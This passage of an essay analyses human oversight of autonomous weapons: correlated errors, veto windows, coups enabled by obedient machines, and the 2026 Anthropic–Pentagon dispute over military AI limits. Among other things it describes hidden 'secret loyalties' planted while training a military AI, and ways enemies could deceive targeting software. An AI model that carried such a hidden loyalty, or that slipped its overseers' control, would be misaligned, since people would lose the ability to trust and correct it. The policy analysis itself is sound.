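If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, on average ten of them will do so each day, and almost never more than 25. Suppose 1,000 copies of a weapon make no errors on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day something unusual happens and each copy makes one wrong attack. For example, the enemy might repaint its lorries to look like ambulances, and the weapons might start treating real ambulances as lorries. Both forces average ten wrong attacks a day, so a test that measures only the average would not show that the weapons make 1,000 wrong attacks at once.

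An enemy can also look for such faults deliberately. Ukrainian experts read the unencrypted memory of a crashed Russian drone. Someone who recovers a working weapon could test disguises on it until one worked, and that disguise would probably fool other weapons of the same type.

People make shared mistakes too. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned the same habits from the same training, and the outdated entry for the school in Minab could have misled any analyst who used the database. Heller adds that members of close-knit groups under stress tend to persuade one another to agree. Once a fault is found, engineers can correct every copy of the software within days, while retraining a thousand soldiers takes months. The difference between people and software is greatest in the first few hours, before the fault is corrected, when a soldier in the next street may look at an ambulance and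 not fire.

### Testing the weapon instead of relying on the operator

Cummings's simulator studies measured how many vehicles one person can supervise. According to Heller, Cummings's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) responds to human limits by proposing "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control, which she calls an "illusory concept". People would first choose a lawful target or class of targets, then make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would do both before the fighting, when they have time to think, consult one another and change their minds. Heller endorses the idea because certifiers would be less tired, angry and hurried than anyone watching a screen during a battle.

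Moving the decision earlier removes the veto window and the operator's hard job with it, but testers must then show in advance that the weapon rarely picks a wrong target, which is also hard. To be 95% confident that it does so less than once in 1,000 attacks, they need about 3,000 independent trials without an error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). If they see one error, they need about 4,700 in total. The trials also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used, including the enemy's attempts to deceive it, and a software update may mean starting again.

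Calm people also make mistakes, as the long-outdated entry for the Minab school shows. Heller concedes that certification reduces human error but doesn't eliminate it. Certification also can't account for anything that happens after launch, such as a bus stopping next to a tank.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), by an Australian-led team, makes a similar proposal in military terms. It criticises the idea of control for assuming that a person micro-manages a fairly simple machine. It proposes that people command machines as officers command subordinates, by setting the aim, the constraints and the acceptable risk and leaving the details to them. Western armies already try to lead soldiers this way. But officers trust subordinates because they have proven competent at the task, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines meet several principles of this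 style of command only in some contexts. Commanding machines this way therefore depends on the same test results as certifying them.

### Dignity and responsibility

Some objections would stand even if the machine made no mistakes. One is that killing by machine denies the victim's dignity, because the machine doesn't understand what it means to take a life and handles the victim as data. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, finds the foundations of this view weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. Heller answers that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't see its victims as individuals either, and that homing torpedoes have selected which submarines to attack since the 1960s with little protest. He admits that nobody can refute a person who rejects killing by machine whatever the consequences. Another objection is that when a weapon kills civilians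 in a way nobody foresaw, there may be no one to hold responsible. Heller replies that this gap already exists, since a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime. He says the important question is whether machines would make such unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do, and answering it again requires error rates.

### Person, machine, or both

The empirical part of the dispute is about how a person deciding alone, a machine deciding alone, and the two together compare when they have the same targets, sensor data and deadline. In an invented example with 900 valid targets and 100 civilian objects, the person would wrongly attack 20% of the civilian objects and miss 10% of the valid targets, while the machine would wrongly attack 10% and miss 5%. When they work together, the machine attacks unless the person stops it. The deadline is so short that the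 person finishes only 39% of reviews in time, as in the earlier example of one operator with four units, and a person working alone fires only after finishing a review.

| | Ample time: wrong attacks | Ample time: valid targets missed | Short deadline: wrong attacks | Short deadline: valid targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 | 90 | 8 | 584 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
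| Both, errors unrelated | 2 | 131 | 7 | 78 |
| Both, person also makes every error the machine makes | 10 | 90 | 10 | 63 |

The machine is more accurate than the person in both respects, but adding the person prevents eight of the machine's ten wrong attacks if there is enough time and their errors are unrelated. If everything that fools the machine also fools the person, adding the person prevents none of the wrong attacks and loses 45 valid ones. A commander who knew only how accurate each is alone could not tell which of these situations he was in.

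A shorter deadline reduces the protection the person provides. When errors are unrelated, he blocks about eleven valid attacks for every wrong one he stops, whichever deadline he has, but the shorter one gives him time to stop only three wrong attacks.

A fair test of all three arrangements would use crews who had spent weeks with a machine that was nearly always right, since students meeting it for the first time would probably check it more carefully than a real crew does. The test would also need disguised targets and places that the software's designers had not prepared for. An army could run it on recordings from past operations, provided that it knew what each recorded object actually was.

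## The argument that the controller's intent matters more

A fair comparison of how well people and machines choose targets requires someone to decide which targets were wrong. If the controller decides, a weapon could get a perfect score while killing the controller's political opponents. Some critics therefore worry less about weapons that make mistakes than about weapons that work exactly as the controller intends. A government that wants soldiers to fire on a crowd needs many of them to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell a reporter. With autonomous weapons, the government needs fewer people, and perhaps eventually only one.

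### From dictators to coups

Human Rights Watch made this argument early, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Much of the report is about whether robots could obey the law of war, but it also warns that a dictator could use them against his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him. Arkin had counted a robot's lack of anger as an advantage, but Human Rights Watch pointed out that the robot would also lack pity.

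*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the worry from dictators to small groups trying to seize power, including in democracies. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the country running. If AI systems could do that work, a leader who controlled the systems could manage without most of those people. The report also describes "secret loyalties". Someone who helps train a military AI system might secretly make it obey them, and nobody would notice until they used it. The real controller could then be someone outside the chain of command.

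Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats still need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". He grants that rival powers with their own drones might prevent a conquest, but argues that each power could still repress its own population, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

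Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that one person could in theory command ten million drones. No trial has come close to that number. At 100 drones per operator, ten million drones would need 100,000 operators, and a leader would have to depend on all of them. The warning therefore applies to weapons that nobody supervises. With supervised weapons, the danger depends on how many weapons each operator controls.

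Amodei accepts that democracies may have legitimate uses for fully autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Amodei's company, Anthropic, of exaggerating dangers to win regulation that would hurt its competitors, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made a similar charge. Even if they are right about Anthropic's motives, a leader with autonomous weapons would still need the cooperation of fewer soldiers.

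### Sparing a lawful target

A soldier's freedom to hold fire may matter even when the controller acts lawfully. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, even if the weapons follow the law of war better than people do. That law permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but never obliges them to. The paper retells George Orwell's story of fighting in the Spanish Civil War, when he saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell saw "a fellow-creature" and did not shoot.

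A weapon set to attack every lawful target would have fired. Soldiers are permitted to attack legitimate targets, but they use that permission selectively. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that such weapons would attack every legitimate target, all the time. They also value the choice for its own sake. While a person can still decide not to fire, even on a whim, neither the attacker nor the target has to regard the killing as settled in advance.

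It is hard to know how many lives a soldier's freedom to hold fire saves. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. A commander can also program a weapon to attack fewer targets than the law allows, for instance only vehicles that are firing. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also concede that a machine might reduce suffering enough to outweigh the loss of choice. Their argument is easiest to accept when the machine is only slightly better than the soldier, because a civilian shot by a frightened soldier gains nothing from that soldier's freedom to hold fire.

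People who make this argument count a person "on the loop" as having meaningful control, since that person supervises the weapon and can still intervene. But being able to intervene doesn't ensure that the person will see a reason to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. An operator watching a symbol on a radar screen would not have seen the trousers, and so would not have had that reason to hold fire.

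### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. A military court sent him to prison for five years. His troops went in under other officers, and in early June the army killed at least hundreds of people. Xu's refusal did not prevent the massacre, because his superiors could replace him.

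Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saved some lives at My Lai in South Vietnam on 16 March 1968. He saw American soldiers killing villagers, landed between the soldiers and a group of people they were approaching, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He then had about ten villagers flown to safety and reported the killing to his superiors, who ordered it to stop. By then the soldiers had killed 347 people by the US Army's count, or 504 by the Vietnamese count.

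Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone. He was a witness who could see the village for himself and had his own means of intervening. His superiors were willing to stop the killing, although the Army then concealed the massacre for more than a year. A drone operator working alone may have no such witness nearby. If the order comes from the head of government, there may be nobody higher to report it to.

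Refusal can also decide who governs. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. The plotters had other problems, including large crowds and divisions within the army, so it is hard to say how much this one refusal mattered. But they needed troops willing to attack and could not find enough in time.

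Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) gives a strong reason not to count on people refusing to kill. It follows a German reserve police battalion of about 500 mostly middle-aged men in occupied Poland. In July 1942, at the village of Józefów, their commander told them to shoot Jewish women, children and old people, and said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men assigned to shoot kept killing. The battalion murdered about 1,500 people that day.

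The men who stepped out suffered no serious punishment, so fear of punishment cannot explain why the others stayed. Browning puts much weight on conformity, since a man who refused left a horrible job to his comrades and risked their contempt. Enough men stayed to do the shooting, so the refusals did not save the victims.

Even so, the policemen's reluctance caused problems for the people organising the murders. Many of the men were distressed after Józefów, and in later operations their superiors gave much of the direct killing to auxiliary units or sent the victims to extermination camps. Autonomous weapons would remove this obstacle more completely, since the people planning an attack would not have to find anyone willing to shoot.

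Disobedient soldiers aren't always a safeguard. In Chile in 1973, the armed forces overthrew an elected president. Weapons that obeyed only the lawful government might have protected him. The value of soldiers' power to refuse therefore depends partly on whether people have more to fear from their leaders or from their army. There are many historical examples of both dangers, but no record of the massacres that leaders never ordered because they expected their troops to refuse. The power to refuse may have done the most good by preventing these.

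### Counting the people who must go along

A simple example shows how fan-out affects the chance of a refusal. Suppose a controller wants to send 1,000 armed drones on an unlawful mission. With 20 drones per operator, 50 people must go along. With 100 per operator, only ten must. If each would refuse with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

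where *n* is the number of operators. It is about 92% for 50 operators and 40% for ten.

Independence is unrealistic, because the operators have the same training, hear the same briefing and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose instead that on nine occasions out of ten they believe the controller's justification, and each refuses with probability 1%. On the tenth occasion they see through it, and each refuses with probability 41%. The average is still 5%, but refusals now tend to come together or not at all:

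| Drones per operator | Operators | At least one refuses, if each decides independently | At least one refuses, if all believe or disbelieve the same story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 92% | 46% |
| 100 | 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The controller can also choose the operators. If 40 of the 50 would never refuse and the other ten would each refuse with probability 25%, the average is again 5%. A controller who needs all 50 then has about a 94% chance of meeting at least one refusal, but one who needs only ten, and knows who is loyal, can pick ten who would never refuse. Leaders who distrust their armies already promote officers for loyalty, so the ability to choose loyal operators may be a bigger danger than the smaller headcount alone.

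One refusal does not stop the mission. It grounds 20 drones in the first case and 100 in the second, and on average 5% of the drones are grounded, however many operators there are. With fewer operators, a refusal is less likely but grounds more drones. A lone refuser may still do a lot of good by warning the victims or persuading colleagues to refuse too. Xu's case suggests that the controller will try to find a replacement first.

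The example considers only the operators. The people who maintain the drones could also refuse, but they are less likely than an operator to know what a particular flight is for.

### An operator with no time to judge an order

Some orders are plainly unlawful when the operator first hears them. An air-defence operator told to shoot down every aircraft leaving the country can decide to refuse before the shift starts, so a short veto window does not affect that decision.

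Other improper orders look legitimate. Suppose a controller orders attacks on insurgents' vehicles and adds the cars of opposition politicians to the list. An operator could discover this only by finding out who was in a car, where it was going and whether any source outside the targeting software confirmed the label. The same checks would catch an honest mistake, so an operator without enough time to judge the target could not judge the order either. In the earlier queueing example, an operator with four units and a 30-second window completed only 39% of reviews in time.

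Automation bias makes this kind of deception easier. Some of the staff who approved the school in Minab as a target reportedly trusted Maven to flag outdated intelligence. A deliberately false entry in the database could have got past them in the same way. Tiredness probably helps the controller too, judging by how readily the sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets accepted an order to shoot.

Giving operators more time, or fewer weapons each, therefore helps with both problems. A more accurate machine spares bystanders when the controller is lawful, but it also helps a criminal controller find the intended victims more reliably. Training can have the same drawback. Drills that teach a crew to act within seconds may help it survive a missile attack, but they could also teach it to act without asking who gave the order or why.

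### Weapons that refuse orders

If the danger is that machines always obey, engineers could build machines that refuse some orders. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel describes a system that rejects an instruction because it conflicts with a higher goal, as a chatbot does when it declines to explain how to make mustard gas. A weapon might refuse to strike a target because many civilians were nearby. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel notes that this implies weapons able to refuse one would be less objectionable.

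A weapon programmed to refuse some orders could be a stronger check on its controller than soldiers are. Every copy would have the same rule, so all of a controller's 1,000 drones would refuse at once, and no threat or appeal to comradeship would change that. But a controller who managed to delete the rule would remove the check from every drone, and installing new software would be far quicker than replacing 1,000 soldiers with more obedient ones.

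A rule that weapons must refuse to serve in a coup would be difficult to write. A drone can estimate from its camera how many people are near a target, but to follow this rule it would have to identify the lawful commander and determine whether a declared state of emergency is valid. A soldier can follow the news and talk to other people about what is happening, but a weapon may have only the information its controller supplies.

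Software designed to refuse unlawful orders would also refuse some lawful ones. Suppose commanders issue 10,000 lawful orders and ten unlawful ones, and the software refuses 1% of the lawful orders and 90% of the unlawful ones. It would refuse 100 orders wrongly and nine rightly. After the first few failures in combat, commanders would demand an override. If the controller holds the override, the weapon refuses only the controller's subordinates. If someone else holds it, that person can disarm the controller during a war.

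Critics therefore object that refusal rules transfer power to whoever writes them. The objection is serious, but a rule-writer who can only block attacks has less power than a controller who can order them. An elected legislature could also write the rules in public, which would give more people a say in the rules than in the orders. The danger is greater if one company writes the rules privately, and greatest if the rules contain a hidden exception that lets their author use the weapons as well as stop them. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about this kind of secret loyalty.

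Holland Michel argues that a machine that prevents a person from breaking the law takes away some of that person's agency, because the person has not chosen to obey. This loss will seem minor to anyone whose life the machine saves, but it could also have practical consequences. Operators who expect the weapon to catch unlawful orders may stop looking for them, just as they stop checking labels that are usually right.

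Programming weapons to refuse unlawful orders would not answer Shany and Shereshevsky's argument either. The man Orwell chose not to shoot was a lawful target, so a weapon programmed to refuse only unlawful orders would have shot him.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public over reliability, judgement and control. Anthropic barred the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, through limits in its contract and safeguards built into the models. The Pentagon wanted the limits removed and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

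In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work on making them reliable enough. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet.

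Amodei did not say whether "critical judgment" meant telling a bus from a missile launcher or refusing an unlawful order. In an essay a month earlier, he had written that his main fear was that too few people could control such weapons. He did not repeat that fear in his statement, and he explained how a government might abuse AI only when discussing surveillance.

The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon publicly said it had no intention of removing people from targeting decisions. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. He also attacked Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains into its models, as an attempt to impose "corporate laws" on Americans.

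Michael's language was abusive, but he was raising the objection about who writes the rules. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic would have to reply that it was declining to supply a product and had no power to command anyone. That distinction is fair as long as the military can buy from someone else.

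"Any lawful purpose" is a weak limit for someone who distrusts the controller. American policy does not require a person in the loop, so a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful. The government's lawyers would also usually be the first to judge whether a use was legal. The Pentagon's stated intention to keep people in targeting decisions may have been sincere, but a later secretary could change it. A company can change its principles too, so Anthropic's restrictions would be fragile as the only safeguard.

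The Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep other military contractors from using its models. It also threatened to compel the company's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because the Pentagon would be treating the company as a danger to national security while treating its product as essential to it.

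Anthropic was in some ways in Xu's position, because it was one company refusing and the government could replace it. Nolan reports that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the military use their models for all lawful purposes, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he would seek the same limits as Anthropic. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter supporting Anthropic and urging their own employers to follow its lead. If soldiers become less necessary, the people who build the weapons' software may be among the few whose refusal could still matter.

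The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge. These interim rulings left both cases undecided. The cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so even a final judgment might not settle who should control autonomous weapons.

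### Which harm arises when

The airfield battery from the first section can do harm through its operator's mistakes or through its controller's orders. In the table, an operator is reliable if they usually notice when the machine has picked a wrong target, whether or not they would be willing to refuse an order.

| | Controller gives lawful orders | Controller gives unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|
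| **Reliable operator** | The least harm: rare mistakes that nobody catches in time, and civilian deaths that the law permits | The intended victims die, with few accidental deaths, unless the operator recognises the crime and refuses |
| **Unreliable operator** | Accidents: the battery shoots down a mislabelled airliner, or the operator blocks a shot that would have saved the airfield | Both intended victims and bystanders die, and the operator may not notice that there is an order to refuse |

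## What designs and rules do about each problem

Most proposals for keeping people in charge of autonomous weapons try to make the operator more reliable. Some would also hinder a controller with criminal plans, while others would make those plans easier to carry out.

### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the number mainly on research about drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of the traffic. Extra time helps less beyond about seven seconds.

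ARI's longer policy paper cites a 2017 laboratory study by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter for this claim. Participants watched animated traffic clips of one to 20 seconds, then placed the cars on a plan of the road. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to around seven to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20. They also knew that everything they saw was a car. An operator has to judge how an object is moving and whether its label is right, so the study is better evidence that three seconds is too short than that five is enough.

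ARI also argues that waiting more than about ten seconds can have drawbacks. It cites research in which people identified targets less well when position updates arrived roughly ten seconds late. But those people were working from old positions, while an operator who studies a live display for ten seconds sees current ones, so this research gives little reason to keep the window short.

The group's military example is the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. ARI says the time from detection to impact was less than ten seconds, whereas Coco says the crew had about a minute to decide. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum "doesn't fix that problem". The proposed law might not have applied, because it would exempt weapons that intercept incoming missiles, and the battery's computer had labelled the Tornado a missile. If the exemption depends on the type of target, a wrong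 label can remove the law's protection when the operator needs it.

In the earlier queueing example, an operator with four units would finish only about 8% of reviews within five seconds. ARI describes five seconds as a minimum and expects commanders to set longer windows where civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. The minimum would still rule out weapons that request approval and fire in the same instant. However, commanders may come to treat five seconds as sufficient because it is legal.

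The five-second minimum does almost nothing about controller intent, because no operator could discover in that time that a car belongs to an opposition politician. Commanders could also waive the minimum for operational reasons, but they would have to notify Congress. The notification requirement is the only part of the proposal that might worry a controller, because it alerts people outside the chain of command.

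### What happens if the operator does nothing

A minimum window doesn't settle what the weapon should do when the time runs out. The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew up five levels of control in 2014 that make the difference clear:

| Level | Who picks the target | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, after deliberating | No attack |
| 2 | A person, from a list the program offers | No attack |
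| 3 | The program | No attack |
| 4 | The program | The weapon attacks when the time for a veto runs out |
| 5 | The program | The weapon attacks, and nobody can intervene |

Sharkey rejected levels 4 and 5. He thought giving a person only a short time to veto an attack would reinforce automation bias and leave no room for doubt. He also distrusted level 3, where a person approves the program's choice, because people tend to accept what a machine proposes. He accepted level 2, where a person chooses from the program's list of targets, if the person had time to consider whether any target on the list was permissible.

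The experiments in earlier sections support his doubts about level 3, but they don't show that approval is useless. Ruff's drone operators did better in some respects when the software needed their consent than when it acted unless they objected. Requiring approval is easiest to justify when an attack can be delayed, because an operator who freezes can let an incoming missile through.

Requiring approval also makes it easier to resist an unlawful order, because an operator who would never openly defy a commander might still be willing to delay. At level 3, the operator can hold up an attack by being slow or by claiming to be unsure of the target. At level 4, the operator has to press "stop", and the log will record who did it.

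The approval has to apply to a particular attack. ARI describes how the US Army put Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, so that firing would need a deliberate human step. A tactical director then took that step by ordering launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The change triggered an automatic engagement that shot down the American F/A-18. The director either hadn't known this would happen or had forgotten it in the heat of the moment.

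### Caps on the number of weapons

A cap on the number of weapons per operator would help with both problems, since operators would have more time per target and a criminal controller would need more operators. But a lawful army would also need more operators, and in Ukraine they are scarce and the enemy hunts them.

The right cap on units per operator depends on the veto window, so no single number would suit every weapon. In the queueing example, an army that wants operators to finish 90% of reviews in time would need a window of about 138 seconds if each operator supervised four units, 69 seconds for two units, and 55 seconds for one. With a window of only 30 seconds, the army would miss its target even if every weapon had its own operator.

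A cap on drones per supervisor would also be easy to evade. A force could count a swarm as one drone, or count people as supervisors if they launch the drones but never look at a target. A limit on how many targets one person may approve per hour would be harder to evade, and an inspector could check it against the logs. The limit wouldn't affect weapons that attack without approval unless the rule also required approval.

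### Displays that show doubt

ARI gives the hypothetical example of a naval officer whose screen shows 94% confidence that a boat is hostile. She has time to read the number but not to find out why the software might be wrong. The radio signal that the software matched to the boat may have come from another vessel, or its training data may not have included that type of hull from that angle.

Showing a machine's confidence can help people who have another source of information to compare it with. In a 2006 simulator study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots used a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who didn't, and were more likely to change their response when the aid's first advice turned out to be wrong. But they could also feel how the simulated aircraft was responding,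 while an operator who sees only what the software displays has no second source.

A confidence score is also least reliable in conditions unlike the software's training data. According to ARI, Maven's image-recognition software was trained on data from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added satellite images of the country. Software in that position can report high confidence when it is wrong, which would falsely reassure the operator.

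A display could instead show where the evidence came from, how old it is and who entered it. At Minab, this might have prompted someone to look for newer photographs of the school. It might also reveal that a minister's office had added a name to a target list. But a controller who runs the database can falsify its entries, so an independent body would need to keep a copy.

### Training and certifying crews

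Training probably helps, judging by the West Point cadets, though nobody has shown how much of the benefit lasts through months of working with a machine that is nearly always right. A certificate would be more informative if crews had to earn it by catching planted errors under a realistic deadline and renew it regularly.

ARI also wants the weapon certified before the military awards a contract. The supplier would provide a "model card" stating what data the software was trained on, where testers had validated it, how it fails and where commanders shouldn't use it. An operator who knew that the software had no training data from snowy conditions would have a specific reason to doubt it in winter.

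High standards for operators can increase the danger from the controller. If certification takes years, an army will have few certified supervisors and will want each to oversee many weapons. The controller then needs fewer people to cooperate and may also influence who gets certified. Experts may recognise a criminal order sooner than novices would, but this helps only if one of them refuses to carry it out.

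Armies could reduce this danger by using a lottery to assign operators. In the earlier example, a controller who needed only ten of 50 operators could pick ten who would never refuse. If the ten were chosen by lottery, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 41%. A controller who has seized power could abolish the lottery, but doing so openly would warn others that something was wrong.

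### Limits set before launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and, Anews reports, those that directly target people. Since 2021 it has proposed that the rest be allowed to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, with limits on the area, duration and scale of each use. It would also keep them away from places where civilians are present. A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, set out similar controls.

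These limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a loitering munition's software would mistake one civilian vehicle for a tank, on average, for every 50 square kilometres it searches for an hour:

expected mistakes = 0.02 × area in km² × time in hours

A munition that searches ten square kilometres for an hour is expected to make 0.2 mistakes, and limiting it to one square kilometre for ten minutes cuts that to about 0.003, a sixtieth as many. It will also find fewer tanks, so limits this tight are practical only when the commander already knows roughly where the target is. The formula holds only if the rate of mistakes is constant. If a column of refugees enters the area, the rate may rise a hundredfold, and a short time limit protects them better than a small search area.

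Limits set in advance need no radio link, so they are more useful than a veto under heavy jamming. The evidence for them is mainly arithmetic, since no published trial appears to compare mistaken attacks with and without them.

A limit on weapons hinders a criminal controller only if it is hard to remove. A state that never acquires weapons able to hunt people can't suddenly turn them on a crowd. If the limit is a software setting, the controller can order someone to change it. A weapon that attacks only vehicles can still kill the controller's opponents in their cars.

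### Leaving the judgement to the commander

Under "meaningful human command", the Australian-led proposal described earlier, a commander would set the terms for attacks and leave individual attacks to the machine. The commander would have time to request new photographs and consult a lawyer, but the proposal works only if the machine is competent.

It is the worst of these measures for controller intent, because the commander may be the controller or owe the post to the controller. Once the order is given, no operator remains who could object to a particular attack. Requiring two commanders from separate services to sign would restore some of that check but cause delay. Sending a copy of each order to an inspector outside the armed forces would also restore some of it.

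Supporters of command-level control often say that it makes clear who is responsible. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use. The prospect of a trial may restrain a commander who expects the government to enforce the law, but it has less effect on one who is committing a crime on the government's behalf.

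### What American rules ask of the operator

American policy requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". ARI complains that an operator could satisfy this by merely scanning a recommendation. The 2023 directive sets no minimum veto window and no cap on weapons per operator. In practice it places more demands on designers, testers and senior officials than on the operator.

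The phrase appears to have remained in Pentagon policy so far in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement. But in June the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV described the requirement as current policy, as did AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The memo pushed for rapid adoption of AI, so it may have weakened the requirement's influence without repealing it.

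The April doctrine, which anticipates AI initiating actions while people monitor, also warns about automation bias. It tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", NDTV reports, and says that relying on AI alone would require "unambiguous ethical guidelines". It doesn't supply those guidelines or specify how long an operator should spend on a target.

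On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The order requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system with an operator on the loop would meet that definition, and a system whose results an officer reviewed afterwards might too.

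The same order is directly relevant to controller intent. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or stop the military from using it. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. This is reasonable because a supplier that can switch off a weapon in wartime is dangerous, especially if an enemy hacks the supplier. But the rule also removes a possible obstacle to an unlawful command, and could exclude weapons whose makers can enforce a refusal. The order defines the chain of command as existing to accomplish "a lawful objective", but does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful.

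A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with questions about the update. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons operate within a limited area, that someone can stop their attacks, and that enemies can't easily manipulate them. He worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces.

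Congress may go further than the directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would set up a database of failures and near misses, which could eventually show how often operators catch mistakes. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

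AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a separate provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver of the directive, including its reason and duration. These notices would come too late to stop a coup, but they could reveal waivers building up gradually if the official granting them obeyed the rule.

Written rules may also have limited influence on the people building the weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.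 Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small. Still, the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts it had authorised for the office that helps teach the principles.

### A command for autonomous warfare

In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The services also have to create career fields for robotics. If those careers include supervising weapons, operators could spend years learning how particular machines fail, as Hawley wanted for Patriot crews.

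A single command could also concentrate expertise and authority among fewer people. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mostly to build and sustain unmanned forces, so it won't necessarily decide whom they attack. That would change if the command's specialists supervised weapons for the rest of the armed forces.

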